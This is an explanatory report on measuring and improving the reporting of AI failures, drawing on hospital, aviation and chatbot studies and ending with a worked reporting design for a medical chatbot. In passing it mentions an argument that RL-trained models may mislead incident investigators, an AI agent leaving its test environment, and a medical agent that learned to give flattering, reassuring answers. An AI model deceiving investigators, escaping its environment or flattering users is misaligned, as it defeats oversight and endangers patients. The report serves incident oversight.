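When several people can see the same problem, how quickly their reports arrive indicates how readily people report it. Liu and colleagues used this to distinguish New York neighbourhoods with few fallen trees from those where few people report them. They started counting reports after the first one for each problem, because the city didn't know the problem existed until then, and stopped when the city inspected it or a fixed period ended.

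reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ total time observed

If the city observes 100 fallen trees for 10 days each and receives 250 repeat reports, the rate is 250 ÷ 1,000, or 0.25 reports per tree per day. At that rate, the first report of a newly fallen tree would take four days on average. If neighbours would clear an unreported tree after eight days, the chance that someone reports it first is 1 − e^(−0.25 × 8), or 86%. In a neighbourhood with half the reporting rate, the chance is 63%.

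Liu and colleagues estimated that people took 2.2 days to report a hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days to report a comparable one in Queens. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, the delay was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. The researchers checked their method on damage from Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, because they knew roughly when that damage had occurred. Predicted and actual delays correlated strongly when averaged over groups of incidents (0.88), but only weakly for individual incidents (0.20). The method is therefore much better for comparing neighbourhoods than for predicting when someone will report a particular tree.

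Liu and colleagues' method would work for few chatbot failures, because a conversation usually has only one witness. They say it does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. It also needs reports from different people and some chance that each kind of problem will be reported.

A developer could still apply the calculation to failures that many people see, such as a false AI summary at the top of a popular search page. For flaws that affect many private conversations, it would show how quickly the developer hears about a flaw, but not what share of the failures people report. Twenty reports in a day might mean that 20 users encountered the flaw and all complained, or that 2,000 encountered it and 1% complained.

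### Weighting reports by how likely they were

If a developer knows the reporting probability for each kind of failure, it can work backwards from the reports.

estimated failures = reports ÷ reporting probability

In the earlier example, an offensive reply had a 20% chance of being reported, and a wrong medical answer had a 0.5% chance. The developer received 20 reports of offensive replies and 5 of wrong medical answers. Dividing each count by its reporting probability gives an estimated 100 offensive replies and 1,000 wrong medical answers, which correctly ranks wrong medical answers as more common.

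The medical estimate is much less certain than the other. Allowing for chance alone, five reports are compatible with anywhere from about 320 to 2,300 failures. If the true reporting probability were 0.25%, the estimate would double. The developer can't calculate that probability from the reports, so they have to get it from an audit or another method.

Weighting can't correct for a group that never reports. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers to English speakers and 100 to Yoruba speakers. English speakers report 10% of theirs, while Yoruba speakers report none because the feedback form is only in English. Weighting turns the 10 English reports into an estimate of 100 failures, but there are no Yoruba reports to weight, so the total estimate is 100 instead of 200. Collecting reports for longer wouldn't fix this. The developer could assume the Yoruba speakers are similar to the English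 speakers, but that would be a guess, and probably a bad one if the model is worse in Yoruba. To find out, the developer would have to audit Yoruba conversations or ask the speakers directly.

### Finding groups that suffer more harm

A developer may be able to learn which groups suffer most without estimating the total number of failures. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of reports with its share of the people who use a system. If a group makes up 10% of users and 17.5% of reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

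The group might simply be more willing to report. Suppose the developer is confident that the group sends at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the average user.

relative harm ≥ over-representation ÷ relative reporting = 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4

The group then suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. To work this out, the developer needs to know how much more one group could be reporting than others, but not what share of harm people report.

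Dai and colleagues designed their test so that a developer can check the results after every report without raising too many false alarms. One version works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler wins money when a report comes from that group and loses a little when it does not. The odds are fair or unfavourable to the gambler if the group is not over-represented beyond the chosen limit. In that case, the gambler's money has at most a 1-in-290 chance of ever growing 290-fold. The test flags a group only when this happens, so with 29 groups, the chance of wrongly flagging any of them is at most 10%.

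The researchers applied this test to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. The test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the greatest risk. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, while a real monitoring team would have had to suspect it first.

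A harder test used records of about 183,000 rejected mortgage applications from 2019 and simulated which applicants would complain. The goal was to find groups in which lenders often rejected people whose debts were low relative to their income. The betting version did well, even when the people with the worst finances were the most likely to complain. On average, the first group it flagged had 1.65 to 1.98 times the average rate of such rejections. A faster version was less reliable, and in one setting the first group it flagged had only 1.05 times the average rate.

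This test also misses harm to groups that rarely report it. A group that suffers twice the average harm but is only 40% as likely to report it would send 0.8 times its expected share of reports, so it would look safer than average. The method also requires the developer to know each group's share of users. That is fairly easy for languages, countries and model versions, but developers often don't know their users' race or income.

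### Choosing what to divide by

Even a complete count of failures can't show how risky a system is without a measure of exposure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers self-driving cars the one area of AI where this problem has largely been solved, because regulators can calculate crashes per mile. (The American crash-reporting order does not itself collect mileage.) For deepfakes and automated hiring, nobody knows how many files the software generates or how many decisions it influences.

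Hospitals have better records, but Santoro describes three things they could count. The table uses invented numbers for a hospital with 20 harmful events linked to AI in a year.

| Measure of exposure | Number | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI output, whether or not anyone sees it | 2,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation | 40,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
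| Patient encounters in which AI was active | 10,000 | 1 in 500 |

All three rates are correct, but the first is easy to manipulate. If the software began updating its risk scores twice as often in the background, the rate would halve even though no patient would be safer. The second measure comes closest to the moments when AI affects care, but most hospital record systems do not log these decisions. Santoro also wants hospitals to calculate rates separately by race, gender and insurance status, because an overall average can hide much worse results for one group.

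Dividing by exposure also cannot correct for entries of very different sizes, like those in the AI Incident Database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures by AI agents, records a malware campaign once, no matter how many victims it had. It warns that its counts do not estimate how common such failures are.

### The chatbot self-harm estimate

As described earlier, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots became safer per conversation for Americans seeking support about suicide or self-harm. No company had published a complete count of these conversations, or of those in which the chatbot responded badly, so the researchers built their own in three steps:

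1. They estimated the number of Americans using chatbots each week from ChatGPT's user numbers, the share of its users in the United States, and its share of web traffic. The total rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Added up over each year, this gave the exposure.
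3. They multiplied the exposure by the share of bad responses, which they estimated from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

The table adds the matching entries in the AI Incident Database. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
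| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful conversations ÷ exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |
| Database entries per million harmful conversations | 0.8 | 3 | 3.6 |

The estimated harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. Dividing the database entries by exposure would have shown a doubling instead, because entries rose sixfold while exposure only tripled. The results probably differ because each harmful conversation became an estimated 3.6 times as likely to produce a database entry (last row), though the exact figure is unreliable because there were only two entries in 2024. Adjusting for exposure does not correct for changes in reporting.

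The fall depends entirely on OpenAI's figures for bad responses, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every company's chatbots. If a third of the 2025 conversations took place on other companies' chatbots and 60% of those still went badly, the total would be about 5.1 million harmful conversations, and harm per conversation would have fallen to 0.70 of its earlier level, not 0.56. An error in the 0.15% figure matters less for the trend. If the true share were 0.3% in both years, both totals would double, but the fall in harm per conversation would be the same.

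The researchers ran many simulations in which their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The improvement appeared in 58.6% of the simulations, which gives them modest confidence in it. Their model could not classify the trend in another 31.6%. The error ranges were rough judgements, so even the 58.6% is uncertain.

### A broader ratio of incidents to use

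Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) attempted a similar adjustment for advanced AI as a whole in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They combined database incidents, lawsuits and companies' moderation figures into an index of incidents, and users, messages, computing and business spending into an index of use. Between 2023 and 2025, the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two data sources.

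That consistency shows the fall does not depend on any one source, but several sources could share the same bias. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy. To explain the whole fall, the chance of an incident being counted would have had to drop to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That seems unlikely in only two years, but a smaller drop could explain part of the fall. The index of incidents also counts account bans, which can rise because a company looks harder for misuse.

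The size of the fall depends heavily on the measure of use. Database incidents per dollar of business spending on AI models fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level, because spending grew 25-fold. Trout and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell only to 87.5% of their 2024 level in 2025. Their comparison covers one year and a different kind of incident, but the number of messages is a much more direct measure of a chatbot's opportunities to fail than spending is.

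## Which reporting designs reduce blind spots, and at what cost?

The best way for a developer to get more failures reported depends on why people don't report them. A shorter form helps a nurse who has no time, but not one who saw nothing wrong. The table lists the main designs by the stage at which reports are lost. Most of the evidence comes from healthcare and aviation, so these designs are promising but largely untested for AI.

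| Why no report arrives | Design | Where organisations have tried it | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises the failure | Reminders and direct questions | Hospitals | Staff or users, who are interrupted |
| Reporting takes too long | A quicker form or app | Clinics and hospitals | Whoever builds and runs it |
| A group has no suitable channel | Its own channel, with the reporter's role recorded | Hospitals and aviation | Staff who run another channel |
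| People fear the consequences | Confidentiality, an independent recipient, protection from penalties | Aviation, hospitals and, with little success, rail | Taxpayers, and injured people who may lose evidence |
| People expect no response | Replies to reporters | Hospitals | Staff who investigate and answer |
| A company keeps quiet | Compulsory reports | Many industries for serious harm; for near misses, mainly a proposal in AI | Companies and regulators |
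| Nobody knows there is anything to report | Scheduled audits | Hospitals | Reviewers, and people whose records they read |

### Helping people recognise a failure

Education and reminders can greatly increase reporting, but the effect may not last. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* compared one randomly chosen medical centre with two others. Doctors and nurses at the first centre received posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders about reporting suspected drug reactions. During the campaign, the odds of a report were 74 times as high there as at the other two centres. Reporting then gradually declined. Because only one centre received the campaign, the true effect could be much smaller, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

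A chatbot could easily remind its users to report failures. The best time to ask about medical advice is probably a week or two later, when a pharmacist or a blood test may have contradicted it. People would learn to dismiss frequent questions, so it would be better to ask a small random share of users.

Hospitals can also learn about failures from patients' families. *Families as Partners in Hospital Error and Adverse Event Surveillance* (Khan, Coffey and colleagues, 2017) collected reports from the families of children in hospital. According to *Parent reported errors may not make it to medical record*, a trade report on the study, families reported errors at five times the rate of the hospitals' own incident reports. Including their reports raised the overall error rate by almost 16%. Of the errors that families reported, 49% were missing from the child's medical record, so a review of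 the records would have missed them too. Someone had to sort the reports, though, because 102 of the 255 incidents that families described concerned the quality of care rather than safety.

### Easier reporting

The best evidence that making reporting easier increases reports comes from Uganda. Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*, randomly divided health facilities that treat people with HIV into two groups. Staff in both groups learned to report suspected drug reactions on paper and web forms, and received the same posters and reminders. Staff in one group also learned to use a phone app. The 184 facilities with the app sent 10.6 reports per 100,000 patient-months, and the 183 without it sent 5.9. After adjustment, the app raised reporting by 73% (95% interval 26% to 137%).

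This is stronger evidence than the Seattle hospital's test of anonymous reporting, which changed several things at once. Even with the app, staff sent only about one report a year for every 790 patients, so most reactions very likely still went unreported. Some of the burden also fell on staff, who installed the app on their own phones.

### Channels for groups that report little

In the emergency departments Okafor and colleagues studied, a form built for doctors eventually brought in about half as many reports as the whole 800-bed hospital received from physicians in a year. *Learning in radiation oncology* describes a department that redesigned its reporting system with help from several professions. The department also ran training and invited an oncologist to represent colleagues at monthly meetings. Oncologists filed none of the reports in a 2019 survey and 9% in 2021.

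The department could see this change only because it knew each reporter's role. Similarly, *Interorganisational Patient Safety Incident Reports* found that physicians filed 19% of near-miss reports over several years but 34% in 2021, a shift that a total would have hidden. Recording roles takes almost no effort, but it can identify people in a small team. If a company has only one paediatrician, that role identifies them, so the form should offer broad categories such as "clinician".

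Additional channels add details to existing reports as well as bringing in new ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7%.

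### Protecting and answering reporters

When nurses were asked what would help them report, more chose protection from blame or exposure than shorter forms. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 59% chose an explicit no-blame policy, 59% anonymity or confidentiality, 55% feedback and 49% shorter forms. These are opinions, whereas the Ugandan trial measured what people did.

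Reporting has increased by very different amounts under anonymous systems. Unal and Intepeler (2020), in *Medical error reporting software program development and its impact*, found that the reporting rate for medication errors more than tripled when a hospital's children's units switched from a written system to an anonymous web form. The nurse survey cites a 34% rise in all incident reports at another hospital. The first study had no separate comparison group, and the web form may also have been easier to use. For AI failures, confidential reporting is usually better than anonymous reporting, because an investigator who knows who filed a report can ask that person what happened next.

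An independent body can offer people who report failures stronger assurances than a regulator can. Wei and Heim argue that people trust a body that cannot punish them, and that regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make their own oversight look bad. But independence doesn't ensure that companies take part. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on the aviation one, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

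AI developers may well behave more like the railways than the airlines. AI companies compete fiercely, and their staff have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the aviation programmes. AI products also cause harm in many industries, so no single body has the expertise to understand every report.

Replies seem to help when people doubt that anyone will act. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 31% of staff said a lack of feedback discouraged them from reporting, and 30% said the same of long and complex forms. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* describes two Australian hospitals where reporting rose after feedback improved, but the hospitals had also added training and new ways to report. The 2022 hospital study of replies to physicians, described earlier, is better evidence.

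### Checking without waiting for a report

These designs don't help when nobody reports a failure, which happens even when patients die. *Patient safety in primary care* cites a study of 113 Swedish malpractice claims over deaths and serious injuries. Medical officers had reported only 20% of the cases to the national health board. A scheduled audit of randomly chosen records avoids this problem, but it takes reviewers' time and somewhat reduces the privacy of the people whose records they read, most of whom have made no complaint.

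### Wei and Heim's seven choices

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system in terms of seven design choices. The table applies their framework to NASA's aviation reporting system and US crash reporting for automated vehicles.

| Dimension | Options | NASA's aviation system | Crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Mostly aviation workers, to a body that cannot punish them | Companies, to their regulator |
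| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Everything short of an accident | Harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open, with some details withheld |
| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, investigation or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | A public file and possible investigation |

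A *hazard* here is a flaw in the system itself, such as a chatbot's tendency to confuse two drugs. A *situation* arises when that flaw is exposed to the outside world, such as when a patient asks the chatbot about one of those drugs.

The two systems differ on most of the seven choices, largely because they have different goals. The nine case studies cover nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, since people are reluctant to report problems to someone who might fine them. They therefore mainly suggest running several systems, each with one goal, and sharing information between them.

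Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting and did not weigh costs against benefits. Their cases show which designs occur together and why some failed, but not how much safer each design made an industry.

### What GovAI and the Citizens and Technology Lab propose

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, responds to the break-in at Hugging Face and similar failures. It recommends that lawmakers:

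1. require reports of near misses
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible
5. specify what data developers must keep
6. encourage early, candid reports by trying out safe harbours
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

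The first two would cover failures that current laws exclude. The fourth and fifth would help investigators work out which agent acted and why. But all seven depend on someone noticing the failure, and none gives users a better way to report one.

In an October memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang object to rules that apply only to models above a certain training cost, because an agent's danger depends more on how freely it acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They want reporting to cover everyone who helps deploy a model. They also call for common standards for reports and later analysis, cheaper ways to report, and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

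Both proposals aim to remove reasons not to report and to make investigations more trustworthy. They differ mainly on who should report. GovAI focuses on the leading developers, which hold the transcripts of their own tests. That focus suits the Hugging Face case but would do little to reveal failures at a clinic that builds a chatbot on a freely available model, where only the clinic and its patients may know that anything went wrong.

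Consumer behavior supports the broader approach. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of people who had trouble with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If AI users do the same, most reports will go to deployers, and developers will need deployers to pass them on. The burden would be greatest for small deployers, which have no compliance staff, so a broad reporting duty makes sense only if the form is very short.

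Matias and Zhang also raise a problem for GovAI's independent investigations. They argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, have incentives to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. That makes GovAI's fifth recommendation, on keeping data, especially important.

### What a useful report contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what such records should include. It divides the causes of an agent's failure into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a broken tool or a misleading web page; and cognitive errors, which are visible lapses in how the agent handled information or acted on it.

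Suppose a medical agent that can search a drug database wrongly tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together. The agent may have learned to give reassuring answers because users rated them highly, the database may have been unavailable, or the agent may have retrieved the warning but not used it. The user sees the same wrong answer in all three cases, but the developer would need to change the training in the first, fix the connection in the second, and investigate why the agent didn't use the warning in the third.

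To distinguish them, an investigator needs three kinds of information.

| Information | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant extracts, with personal details removed | All inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times and anonymised user codes |
| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, settings that affect the output | Training details and a log of what changed in each version |
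| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do, any access it needs | Each attempted action, what the tool returned, and any errors |

Patients can't supply most of this and shouldn't have to. They can describe what happened, and the developer's software can attach the rest.

Developers also have to keep records long enough for failures to be investigated. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept an organisation's inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The man with bromide poisoning had been taking bromide for three months before he reached hospital, so under such a policy his conversation could have been deleted by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, which would surely include medical advice. But longer storage exposes more private conversations to theft or misuse. Some business customers have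 agreements under which the developer stores nothing, so their failures may be impossible to investigate fully.

### Candour against accountability

McGregor thinks fear of lawsuits keeps companies silent and wants them to be able to report without blame. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Wei and Heim also warn that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which would hurt investigators and injured people.

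But for someone harmed by a chatbot, the company's records may be the only good evidence. A broad safe harbour could let a company that had ignored a danger for months escape liability by reporting it the day before a lawsuit. Accountability can also prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study that found identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average when American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, possibly because companies took more care.

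The law could resolve much of this conflict by protecting the report but not the facts behind it. A court could not use the company's own analysis of what went wrong, but the injured person could still obtain the conversation, the model version and earlier complaints. Aviation's waiver is similar, since the FAA can still investigate a violation using other evidence. The protection should also not cover reckless conduct, although companies and victims will disagree about what counts as reckless.

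In the meantime, McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make a company's own product safer, but other developers would learn little from it.

### Volume against the capacity to investigate

A system that accepts only reports of serious harm excludes most of the incidents developers could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, under 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Rare faults are also easier to spot when there are more reports to search.

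More reports are of little use if nobody has time to read them. Hospitals did not investigate many of the harm events they had captured. If a developer receives 10,000 reports a month and each takes 15 minutes to assess, it needs about 16 full-time reviewers. Many reports will be ordinary complaints about the product, and Wei and Heim warn that these can overwhelm a safety system.

The developer could instead read every report of a possible injury and a random tenth of the others. If 200 reports describe possible injuries, that makes 1,180 reports to read, which is work for about two people. A fault that appears in 50 of the other reports would almost certainly turn up in the sample, while one that appears only once would have a 10% chance of turning up.

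Random sampling is better than a higher threshold for accepting reports. A threshold can exclude an entire kind of failure, while a random sample reduces every kind by about the same proportion. The main drawback is that most people would get only an automatic reply, so some may stop reporting.

### Compulsory against voluntary reporting

LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that companies understand AI and its risks much better than governments do, and that requiring companies to report serious events would narrow the gap. Voluntary systems depend on companies wanting to join, as the railways showed. Compulsory systems can produce reports. According to one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers' compulsory reports made up 90% of those in the FDA's central database.

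However, a legal duty covers only what its drafters thought to include. *Information sharing incident reporting and incident response frontier AI risks*, from FMF, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends defining incident reporting precisely. Wei and Heim describe car makers that exploited vague rules, denying that faults were safety-related to avoid handing over documents. But precise rules can also leave loopholes. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts in which the encryption key was stolen too. States that closed this loophole saw a 13.1% fall in complaints about data breaches.

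Near misses are the hardest case for compulsory reporting because a regulator can rarely prove that someone, such as a pilot, nearly made a mistake and kept quiet. GovAI wants these reports to be compulsory, whereas Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. AI companies' logs make some near misses much easier to check, so a duty to report could reasonably cover events with a clear record, such as an agent leaving its test environment. The duty should also require companies to search their logs regularly, to discourage them from avoiding reports by not looking. Reporting would have to remain voluntary for near misses without such a record, such as a patient almost taking the wrong dose.

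Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, make a similar case for combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes an incentive for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith, but nobody has shown that enough developers would pay.

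Combining systems can also create duplicate work. American cybersecurity had at least 45 federal reporting requirements from 22 agencies, according to Wei and Heim. A single entry point would help. The US Coast Guard has a centre that receives reports of spills and rail accidents and sends each to the right agency. Companies could also file a short notice immediately and correct it later. This would have suited Anthropic's break-ins, because the company initially misjudged their cause.

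### A design for a medical chatbot

Suppose a company offers a medical chatbot to the public and through clinics. The chatbot has a million conversations a month, 50,000 of them in Yoruba. These numbers and those below are invented to show how the designs could fit together.

| Channel | How it works | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Button in every conversation, including old ones | One tap marks an answer as possibly unsafe and attaches the log and model version | Wrong answers that users believe |
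| Question two weeks later | A random 2% of users say whether a doctor, pharmacist or test has contradicted the answer | Errors that nothing has yet contradicted, and users who ignore the question |
| Form for doctors, pharmacists and poison centres | The clinician describes the harm and, if the patient agrees, links the conversation | Patients who never mention the chatbot |
| Web form and phone line in every language the chatbot supports | Relatives and other non-users can report without an account | People who do not know a chatbot was involved |
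| Contract with clinics | Clinics must pass on reports from patients and staff | Failures that clinics do not recognise or blame on themselves |
| Confidential line run by an outside body | Staff and contractors can report without telling a manager | Failures that they never see or have come to regard as normal |

Each form would record the person's language and broad role. A doctor would assess reports of possible injury within a day, and anyone who left contact details would hear what the company had found.

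All six channels could still miss a wrong answer that the user believed and nobody questioned. To catch such answers, doctors who speak the language would read 2,000 randomly chosen English conversations and 1,000 Yoruba ones each month. Each language would have its own sample because a single random sample of 3,000 would include only about 150 Yoruba conversations. At ten minutes per conversation, the reading would take 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time doctors.

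The figure to watch is the share of failures that reach the company through the six channels:

share reported = confirmed failures reported ÷ failures estimated from the audit

Researchers estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions were reported, and the company could make the same kind of estimate for AI failures. To calculate the reported share fairly, it would remove duplicates, have a doctor confirm each failure, and count each one in the month of the conversation, even if the report arrived later. In this example, the company opens its Yoruba phone line in February, and the audit finds the same failure rates in January and December.

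| | English | Yoruba | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found in the audit | 20 of 2,000 | 30 of 1,000 | |
| Estimated failures in the month | 9,500 | 1,500 | 11,000 |
| Confirmed reports, January | 95 (1.0%) | 0 (0%) | 95 (0.9%) |
| Confirmed reports, December | 95 (1.0%) | 60 (4.0%) | 155 (1.4%) |

The Yoruba blind spot has begun to shrink, although the combined share has barely moved. Without the audit, the company would see only that reports had risen by 63% and might think the chatbot was getting worse. Because of chance variation in the audit, the true Yoruba share in December could be anywhere from about 3% to 6%, but it is still clearly above zero.

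The company should calculate the share for each kind of failure as well as each language. Otherwise it could improve the total by getting many more reports of obvious errors while dangerous dosing advice still went unreported. An outside body should set the categories in advance, so the company can't drop the ones that make it look bad.

The audit has blind spots too, because doctors miss some errors and transcripts rarely show what patients did next. If clinicians report a kind of harm that the audit has never found, the company should give the auditors those cases and have them reread a sample of old conversations.
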